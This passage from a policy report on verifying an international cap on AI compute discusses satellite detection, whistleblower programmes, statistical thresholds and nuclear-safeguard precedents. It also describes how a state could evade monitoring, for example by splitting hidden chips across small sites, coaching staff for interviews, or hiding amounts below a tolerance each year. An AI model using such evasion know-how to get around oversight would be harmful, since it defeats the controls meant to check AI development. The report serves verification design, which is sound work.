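| 100 | 0.1 MW | 10,000–30,000 | Nothing distinctive outside |

The power figures assume H100s. The Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia provides about 480 H100e per megawatt, so a site with 10,000 H100e of similar Huawei chips would draw about 21 MW. That should make it easier to see than an Nvidia site with the same computing power.

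Much of the evidence for the 10 MW limit comes from one small test. Joshua Clymer built a classifier, a program that decides whether a satellite image shows a data centre. It recognised every data centre in the sample above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

Four misses are too few to conclude that small sites are invisible. Even if the program could recognise half of them, it would miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real limit could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten place it near the top partly because the most recognisable cooling equipment makes economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. They acknowledge that their figure rests on a single public analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

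Recognising a data centre also doesn't show what is inside. US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, with a total capacity of 10,275 MW. These mines and some factories use electricity about as steadily as data centres do. Satellite images can give inspectors a list of places to visit. A large country has perhaps a few hundred sites above 10 MW, so inspectors could visit them all. With a threshold of 1 MW, the list would be much longer and less reliable.

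All of this assumes that nobody is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think that hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e can't be ruled out, although one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. They stress that the evidence on concealment is thin. Satellites can search without the suspected state's permission, but aircraft need permission to fly over its territory, and electricity records come from its power companies.

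Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that the largest possible hidden cluster is on the order of a million H100 equivalents, because Epoch AI has linked most of the world's chips to an owner and could probably trace much of the rest. This limit is weaker than it looks, because knowing who owns a chip doesn't always reveal where it is. Megaspeed was the known buyer of its 136,000 chips, for example, but people still disagree about where they all are.

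A cap on stocks is also hard to verify because it counts chips that are switched off. Chips in storage draw no power and need no cooling, so physical detection methods would miss them. Inspectors could learn about them only from trade and production records or from people.

### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

Large numbers of people work on AI chips and data centres, and some of them could tell inspectors about an undeclared site. Baker and colleagues combine three sources of this kind with the technical methods to make six layers of verification:

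1. security features built into the chips;
2. network taps;
3. sensors that measure power use and similar signals;
4. whistleblower programmes;
5. interviews with staff;
6. national intelligence, including human sources and intercepted communications.

Satellite images and public information would supplement these layers. Baker and colleagues designed the scheme for rules on large-scale AI work, which uses thousands of chips for months, so it was not meant to account for every chip in a national stock. They expect each layer to provide meaningful evidence even if the others fail. The last three layers are the most useful for finding undeclared chips because they don't depend on inspectors knowing where to install a device.

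Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, and states could start them with little preparation, but it is unclear how well they would work. As Baker and colleagues note, a whistleblower programme depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well those people lie. Small sites are again the hardest to find, because they employ fewer people. National intelligence might work without the other side's consent, but a government may be unable to share its evidence without exposing its sources, and would then find it harder to convince other parties.

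Spreading chips over many small sites also carries risks for the party hiding them. Suppose it divides 300,000 undeclared H100e among 300 sites, and each site has a 1% chance of being exposed in a given year. The chance that at least one is exposed that year is 95%. One discovery would show that the register was incomplete, even if the other 299 sites stayed hidden. The calculation assumes that the risks are independent, which is optimistic for inspectors. If the same small group of loyal people runs every site, the chance that any site is exposed could be much lower.

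Combining layers of verification also calls for caution, because they may fail together. If three independent layers each have a 50% chance of detecting a violation, together they have an 88% chance. But if two of them always succeed or fail together, the combined chance is only 75%. Whistleblower programmes and interviews probably overlap like this, since a government that can frighten its engineers into silence can also coach them for interviews. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually become confident in the full set of layers, but expect that for now a determined party could get around the chip-based and device-based ones, so an agreement signed soon would have to rely heavily on people and records.

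## Deciding whether a gap is a violation

Inspectors draw several uncertain estimates of a party's chip stock from its factories, registers and trade records. They need to combine these estimates into a single range, compare it with the declared number, and decide how large a gap justifies action. That decision is partly political, because a lower threshold would catch more cheating but also lead inspectors to accuse more honest parties.

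### Combining the estimates

Analysts usually combine uncertain estimates by Monte Carlo simulation, the method ChinaTalk used for smuggled chips. To estimate a country's stock one year after a cap takes effect, they would do the following:

1. Choose a range for each input, such as the opening stock and the year's additions, and a curve showing how likely each value is.
2. Have a computer draw one random value for each input.
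3. Add the values up as in the stock identity, and record the total.
4. Repeat the draw thousands of times.
5. Sort the totals and discard the lowest 5% and the highest 5%. The rest form the 90% range.

One draw might combine an opening stock of 2.1 million H100e with additions of 0.7 million, for a total of 2.8 million. The next might combine 1.5 million with 1.0 million, for 2.5 million. If the cap is 3 million, the share of draws above 3 million is the estimated chance that the country has exceeded it.

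Suppose the opening stock is uncertain by 0.6 million in either direction and the additions by 0.44 million. Adding these gives 1.04 million, but as with ChinaTalk's total for China, that range is too wide if the errors are independent. If the errors also follow bell curves, the simulation gives √(0.6² + 0.44²), or about 0.74 million.

The result depends heavily on which errors the analyst treats as independent. To estimate chip smuggling in 2025, Epoch AI split the year into three periods, before, during and after a US ban on sales of Nvidia's H20. Independent random draws for each period would have narrowed the full-year range merely because the year was split. Epoch AI therefore multiplied all three by a shared random factor, so that a draw with unusually high smuggling in one period tended to be high in the others too.

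### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

Some errors change from year to year. Analysts might overestimate smuggling one year and underestimate it the next, or misjudge how many wafers went to phone processors. These errors partly cancel, so the total uncertainty over n years grows only with the square root of n. But if analysts use the same wrong yield figure every year, the errors add up and the total error grows in proportion to n.

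| Years of production | Total uncertainty if errors are independent (H100e) | Total error if the same mistake repeats (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 million | 0.44 million |
| 2 | 0.62 million | 0.88 million |
| 3 | 0.76 million | 1.32 million |
| 5 | 0.98 million | 2.20 million |

Suppose a country makes 0.88 million H100e a year at a die yield of 39%, and inspectors assume 30%. If wafer supply limits production, the inspectors will estimate 0.68 million and miss 0.2 million a year, or 1 million over five years. A wrong memory yield would have the same effect on estimates for a producer that is short of memory, as Huawei seems to be.

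In each simulation run, the analyst should draw one yield and use it for every year. The opening stock may need the same yield. Huawei's chips make up more than a third of the estimated stock inside China, so a wrong assumption about the company's past production could distort both the opening stock and the yearly additions.

### A cap of 3 million H100e

Suppose an agreement caps a country's stock at 3 million H100e. The country starts with 1.8 million, as in ChinaTalk's count for China, and adds 0.88 million a year, as in Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei. It would reach the cap after (3 − 1.8) ÷ 0.88 = 1.36 years, or about 16 months. This estimate leaves out imports, other chipmakers and retired chips.

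Suppose the 90% range for the opening stock is 1.2 to 2.4 million. This is about as wide as the earlier range of 1.4 to 2.7 million for China, but centring it on 1.8 million simplifies the arithmetic. For yearly additions, the example uses 0.44 to 1.32 million. The low end is close to Epoch AI's forecast without the Ascend 950PR, and the high end allows for imports and other producers.

The country reaches the cap in five and a half months if both inputs are at the high end, and in more than four years if both are at the low end. The combined 90% range is about seven months to three years, if the two errors are independent and the error in additions repeats every year.

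The table shows how better information changes the answer, assuming that inspections of fabs and packaging lines reduce the uncertainty in additions to 5% and that a full count would do the same for the opening stock.

| Evidence | Opening stock (million H100e) | Yearly additions (million H100e) | Years until the cap (90% range) | Chance of being over the cap after one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
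| Outside estimates only | 1.2–2.4 | 0.44–1.32 | 0.6–3.0 | 24% |
| Production inspected | 1.2–2.4 | 0.84–0.92 | 0.7–2.1 | 19% |
| Opening stock counted | 1.71–1.89 | 0.44–1.32 | 0.9–2.7 | 12% |
| Both | 1.71–1.89 | 0.84–0.92 | 1.2–1.5 | Practically zero |

Inspecting production rules out the slowest cases, but it moves the earliest plausible date for reaching the cap by less than a month. A country would reach the cap early mainly because it already had more chips than anyone thought, and inspecting its fabs won't reveal those chips. For an agreement signed soon, counting the opening stock would therefore reduce the risk of an early breach more than inspecting production would.

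Production inspections matter more as time passes. The possible error in the opening stock stays at 0.6 million, but a production error of 0.44 million repeated each year adds up to more than that after about 16 months, and to more than twice as much after three years.

### Choosing a threshold for action

Suppose the country declares 2.4 million H100e after one year, while the inspectors' central estimate is 2.68 million, a gap of 280,000. If the inspectors have only outside estimates, an honest declaration would produce a gap at least that large about 27% of the time, so the evidence against the country is weak. If they had checked both the opening stock and production, an honest declaration would produce such a gap less than once in 100,000 times.

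Inspectors should choose the threshold before they see the declaration, or they may be tempted to adjust it to suit the party. The next table covers the case where a party hides 200,000 H100e and inspectors have the better evidence, which is uncertain by about 100,000 H100e in either direction.

| Gap that triggers action (H100e) | Chance of flagging an honest party | Chance of missing the hidden 200,000 |
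|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 21% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 5% | 5% |
| 150,000 | 1% | 21% |
| 200,000 | 0.05% | 50% |

A threshold equal to the hidden amount misses half of the violations, because measurement errors make the gap look too small as often as too large. To keep both kinds of mistake at 5%, inspectors need to set the threshold at half the hidden amount, and their uncertainty can be no larger than the threshold. The smallest hidden stock they can reliably detect is thus twice their uncertainty:

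smallest reliably detectable stock = 2 × distance from the centre of the 90% range to either end

With outside estimates only, this is about 1.5 million H100e. Inspecting production reduces it to 1.2 million, and also counting the opening stock reduces it to 200,000. In the earlier example of a party that hides 300,000 H100e, outside estimates alone would reveal the violation only about 16% of the time if the threshold allowed a 5% false alarm rate.

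When few parties cheat, even a test with a low false-alarm rate can flag as many honest parties as cheats. If 100 parties submit declarations and five are false, a test that misses 5% of cheats and wrongly flags 5% of honest parties will flag about five of each. A flagged party is then about 50% likely to have cheated, not 95%, so a flag is a good reason to look more closely but not proof of a violation.

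### How much hidden compute would matter

The threshold should depend on what a party could do with hidden chips before anyone stopped it. For a forbidden training run, negotiators can rearrange the formula for training arithmetic:

hidden H100e that matter = size of the forbidden run ÷ (useful speed per H100e × time before the others can respond)

One H100e performs about 10^15 useful operations per second at the efficiency assumed for the 16-H100 threshold. If the other parties need six months to discover a run and respond, the party needs about 63,000 H100e to finish a run of 10^27 FLOP in that time, 6,300 for a run of 10^26 FLOP, and 63 for a run of 10^24 FLOP.

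To detect 63,000 hidden H100e in a stock of 2.68 million, inspectors would need to know the total to within about 1.2%. To detect 6,300, they would need to know it to within 0.12%. No published estimate of output or smuggling comes close to that accuracy. An agreement with a low limit on training runs therefore has to rely on finding sites and monitoring what they do, with the national total as a check for larger violations.

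AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040, includes a branch with a much larger hidden stock. In it, a covert Chinese project has about 500,000 H100e, while the world has 200 million at the start of 2029. One of the scenario's authors argues that the project would advance slowly because it has far less computing power than ordinary projects. A reader found this implausible, since the pause begins only about a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived. If the reader is right, a hidden stock of 500,000 H100e is too large to tolerate.

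A summary, *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), puts the share of chips the plan would track at 98.5%. If that applied to all 200 million H100e, the remaining 3 million would be enough for six covert projects of this size. Many of those chips would presumably belong to ordinary owners, but a high tracked percentage is still little help in judging whether the untracked chips matter.

How large a gap matters also depends on how many chips everyone else may keep. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one participant suggested that 100,000 hidden processors would give little advantage while legal data centres held vastly more. The same number might give a large advantage if the parties had dismantled the chip supply chain, so a stricter agreement needs a more accurate count.

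### How nuclear inspectors treat missing material

Nuclear safeguards have dealt with similar gaps for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert uranium or plutonium from civilian use to weapons. Its inspectors compare the stock in an operator's books with the stock they measure. The European Nuclear Society's *Material unaccounted for* defines the difference between the two as material unaccounted for (MUF):

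MUF = opening stock + material received or produced − material removed − measured closing stock

A plant that starts with 500 kg, receives 200 kg and ships 180 kg should have 520 kg left. If inspectors measure 517 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 3 kg. Some of that material may be stuck in pipes, and an earlier measurement may have been too high. An honest plant can also have a negative MUF. The IAEA therefore reports the figure with its limits of accuracy. Its inspectors don't have to prove who took any missing material or what it was for.

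Nuclear inspectors judge whether a gap matters by comparing it with a significant quantity, roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make a first nuclear bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. This is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235. A compute cap has no such agreed quantity, and one can't be derived from physics, because the computing power needed for a given result changes as algorithms improve.

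Even when the quantity that matters is clear, accounting can be too imprecise to detect its loss. Suppose a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and the typical error in its balance is 1%, or 80 kg. By the same 5% standards as before, inspectors can reliably detect a loss only if it exceeds about 260 kg, or 33 significant quantities. Nuclear inspectors therefore use seals and cameras as well as the balance.

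### South Africa's past production

The closest nuclear precedent for checking an opening stock is South Africa, which signed a safeguards agreement in September 1991 after producing highly enriched uranium for years without full inspection. The IAEA had to check a complete declaration of past production, much as inspectors would have to if a country with many chips joined a compute cap.

The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) describes how a team reconstructed the output of the country's pilot enrichment plant, which had made HEU from 1978 to 1989 with a two-year interruption. The team calculated how much uranium-235 had entered the plant and how much had left it, and the two amounts did not match. One likely reason was that the plant's managers had not carefully measured the depleted uranium left over from enrichment, because it was worth little. This depleted uranium contained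 a large part of the uranium-235 in the balance.

The team therefore looked for evidence that did not depend on those measurements. It compared the declared output with electricity use, the hours parts of the plant had run, and registers of what went in and came out. These records matched each other and the declared production. South Africa had first offered only the plant's operating records, which the team considered insufficient. It later supplied accounts and electricity data, though the electricity data went back only to 1980.

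Inspectors were also lucky that many of South Africa's records went back to the mid-1970s, since safeguards agreements required countries to keep them for only five years. A compute cap should probably require chipmakers to preserve test results and shipping records from before the cap takes effect, since inspectors can't recreate them later. South Africa did withhold the shipping documents for some imported uranium to protect its suppliers' identities, and a country with many smuggled chips might well want to do the same.

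In September 1992 the IAEA reported that it had "found no evidence" that South Africa's inventory was incomplete, which is weaker than concluding that it was complete. The Belfer Center notes that neither the inventory nor the IAEA's report mentioned a weapons programme. Six months later, South Africa's president disclosed that the country had built nuclear weapons and dismantled them before the agreement took effect.

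South Africa's disclosure that it had built nuclear weapons did not show that its declared inventory was false. By 6 September 1991, ten days before its safeguards agreement took effect, it had melted down the weapons' HEU and returned it to its atomic energy corporation. The declaration therefore covered the material but not its earlier use in weapons. Similarly, a correct chip register could show how many chips a country has without showing what it used them for.

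IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) reports that the inspectors also made four more visits to investigate the discrepancy and examined thousands of records, including technical reports on chemical losses peculiar to the plant. These explained much of the gap in the uranium-235 balance. The team separately estimated how much HEU the plant could have made and found this consistent with the declaration. It gave lower priority to a second discrepancy, at a plant designed for low-enriched uranium, and had still not resolved it in September 1993.

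### Where the comparison fails

Chips should be easier to account for than uranium because inspectors can count them exactly, as they can with dies. Even one accelerator in a million missing from a declared site therefore needs an explanation. The large uncertainties arise where outsiders estimate the number of chips because they can't count them.

Chips also become obsolete much faster than uranium. Uranium-235 made in 1978 was still usable in a bomb in 1993, but a 15-year-old accelerator would be little use for training a leading AI model. Inspectors could therefore count old chips at their rated speed but prioritize finding new ones.

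In other ways, South Africa was the easier case. Its HEU came from one plant, and the government had already given up its weapons and let inspectors visit every site they asked to see. Chips come from several fabs and belong to many owners, and a party to a compute cap would still want computing power. Inspectors would also learn less from a fab's electricity records than from an enrichment plant's, because a fab uses electricity whether it makes AI chips or phone processors.

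NIPP (2026), a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, rejects the comparison between AI and weapons. It argues that counting and capping suits weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose capability and countries compete over inputs such as computing power, fabs and talent. This is a serious objection to the idea that a compute cap would control AI as a whole, but a weaker objection to counting chips, because computing power and fabs are physical things that inspectors can visit. Nuclear material also has civilian uses, and safeguards were designed with that in mind.

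### Is 5% accuracy achievable?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, is optimistic that governments could estimate each other's chip stocks well. He proposed a deal in which the United States and China would each destroy a fraction of their chips when AI reached a certain level of capability. He thinks a comprehensive agreement would be better if it worked, because the remaining chips could do safety research or other useful work. But inspectors would find it much easier to confirm that a chip had been destroyed than to monitor what a working chip was computing.

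The deal requires each side to know roughly how many chips the other has. Greenblatt expects intelligence agencies to estimate the number to within 5%, which he considers sufficient for a minimal version of the deal. He expects this mainly because he doesn't think countries will hide chips until quite late, so ordinary business records will exist. Governments could improve the estimates by opening their records during negotiations.

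Another commenter in the same thread thought 5% was plausible or even likely, but doubted that anyone could be confident of it. The commenter pointed out that SemiAnalysis's and Bloomberg's estimates of Huawei's 2025 production differ by about 50%, and did not expect intelligence agencies to do better than independent researchers within the next few years. China might also reasonably distrust American chipmakers' production records, and the United States might distrust Chinese ones. A rushed negotiation would leave less time to resolve these doubts.

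The reply also noted that the error matters more when the parties destroy more of their chips. Suppose a party hides 5% of its stock and destroys 90% of the rest. It keeps the hidden 5% plus 9.5% from the declared chips, or 14.5% of its original stock. That is 45% more than the 10% the deal intended. If the parties destroyed only half of their chips, the same deception would leave the party with 52.5%, which is 5% more than the intended 50%.

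The public evidence supports the doubts, at least for China. Five per cent of 1.8 million is 90,000 H100e, but the range for smuggled chips alone spans more than 1 million H100e. Smugglers hide their trade from American authorities, so Greenblatt's point about ordinary records applies poorly to roughly a quarter of the stock inside China. Public data on chip locations is also especially thin for China. As of early 2025, Epoch AI estimated that its database of computing clusters covered only about 2% of the Nvidia chips designed for that market.

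Intelligence agencies may have much better information, but their estimates of Chinese nuclear warheads have been imprecise. The Federation of American Scientists' *DIA Estimates For Chinese Nuclear Warheads* finds that past US estimates of China's arsenal varied considerably. When a US intelligence chief gave a figure for the stockpile at the time, it was "the low couple of hundred", which is much less precise than an estimate to within 5%. Agencies could do better with chips, because most chips pass through companies that keep accounts, while warheads are military secrets.

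Five per cent therefore seems a reasonable target for a country that opens its records and lets inspectors test them, but too optimistic for estimates made from outside. Accuracy also depends on preparation before negotiations start. The Institute for Progress recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. This could include agreeing on which records to keep.

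Another participant in the thread objected to a comparison with START, a US–Soviet treaty that reduced nuclear arsenals, because surplus warheads have almost no economic use, while even old chips can do useful civilian work. Destroying chips therefore does more economic harm than destroying warheads, which gives countries an innocent reason to resist.

### Responding to a gap

When a gap exceeds the threshold, inspectors should first ask for an explanation and the records that would support it. For an unexplained gap of 280,000 H100e, they might request wafer maps, memory invoices and lists of chips in transit. Records that different people made for different purposes are the most useful. In South Africa, electricity use and technical reports helped resolve a gap that the uranium accounts could not.

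If the records don't explain the gap, inspectors can measure the most doubtful input again. They might retest rejected dies if the gap depends on yield, or recount a sample of chips if it depends on the register. Further tests reduce false accusations only if their errors are independent of the earlier errors. A second analysis that uses the same yield assumption will probably find the same gap.

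Inspectors may also need to visit places that the party did not declare. Scher and colleagues include such challenge inspections among the ways to locate chips. According to Baker, older nuclear safeguards that concentrated on declared facilities repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections. Later agreements, called Additional Protocols, made it politically easier to inspect suspicious sites.

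Who does the inspecting affects whether others believe the result. AMC Insights (2026), an Uppsala University analysis of past treaties, argues that a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. Countries would also use their own satellites and intercepts. In the treaties AMC Insights covers, all ten clauses that forbid interference with such monitoring are in bilateral agreements, as are all seven bans on concealment. Drafters of a compute cap with many members would therefore have to adapt clauses written for two countries.

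Negotiators can reduce the number of disputes by writing a margin into the cap, which would also let a party keep more chips if it allowed better inspections. Suppose they require the inspectors' estimate plus its uncertainty to stay below 3 million H100e. If inspectors had only outside estimates, their central estimate one year after the start could be no higher than 2.26 million. The party would give up 0.74 million H100e, or about ten months of production. If inspectors had counted the opening stock and production, the limit would be 2.9 million, and the party would give up only about six weeks of production.

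If inspectors ignored every gap below a fixed tolerance, a party could hide slightly less than that amount every year. With a tolerance of 100,000 H100e, a party that hid 80,000 a year would never trigger action, but would have hidden 400,000 after five years. Inspectors should therefore also add up the yearly gaps. If each year's uncertainty is 100,000 and the errors are independent, the uncertainty in the five-year total is about 224,000, so the hidden 400,000 would probably be distinguishable from measurement error.

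But a repeated mistake in the inspectors' yield assumption would produce the same pattern. Five gaps in the same direction justify measuring the yield again before anyone makes an accusation. If the party refuses access, or the new measurement confirms the gap, the other parties can escalate. Scher and colleagues would start with diplomacy, economic sanctions and visa bans, and leave room for stronger measures to disrupt dangerous AI development.
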